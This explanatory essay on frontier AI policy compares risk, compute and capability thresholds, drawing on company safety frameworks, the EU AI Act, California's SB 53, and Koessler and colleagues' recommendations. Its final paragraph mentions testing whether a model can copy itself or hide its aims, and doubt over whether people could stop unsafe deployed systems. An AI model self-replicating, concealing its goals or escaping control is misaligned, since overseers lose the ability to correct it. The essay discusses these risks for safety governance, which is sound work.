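AI companies and governments have mostly avoided setting risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. Instead they use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training, and capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, while no company appeared to have a clear limit on the probability of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations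 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks.

Laws have also tended to avoid probability thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, companies are expected to define levels of risk by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify how probable it has to be.

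Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle. They directly concern the harm people care about, let a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and prevent a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the result. But testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating its risk. Estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

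They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model helps someone cause a pandemic, and expects 20 groups to try each year. Each group's chance of succeeding because of the model must then stay below about 1 in 200,000. Experts would estimate how much help would push a group over that limit, and the company would test whether the model provides it. The test result can be fairly clear, even though the number of groups and the effect of the help are guesses.

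Capability thresholds work less well for loss of control. Testers can check whether a model can copy itself or hide its aims, but Carlsmith and Soares disagree widely about whether people could stop unsafe systems after deploying them. Anyone setting a threshold has to assume an answer to that question. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision companies already make implicitly each time they release a model.
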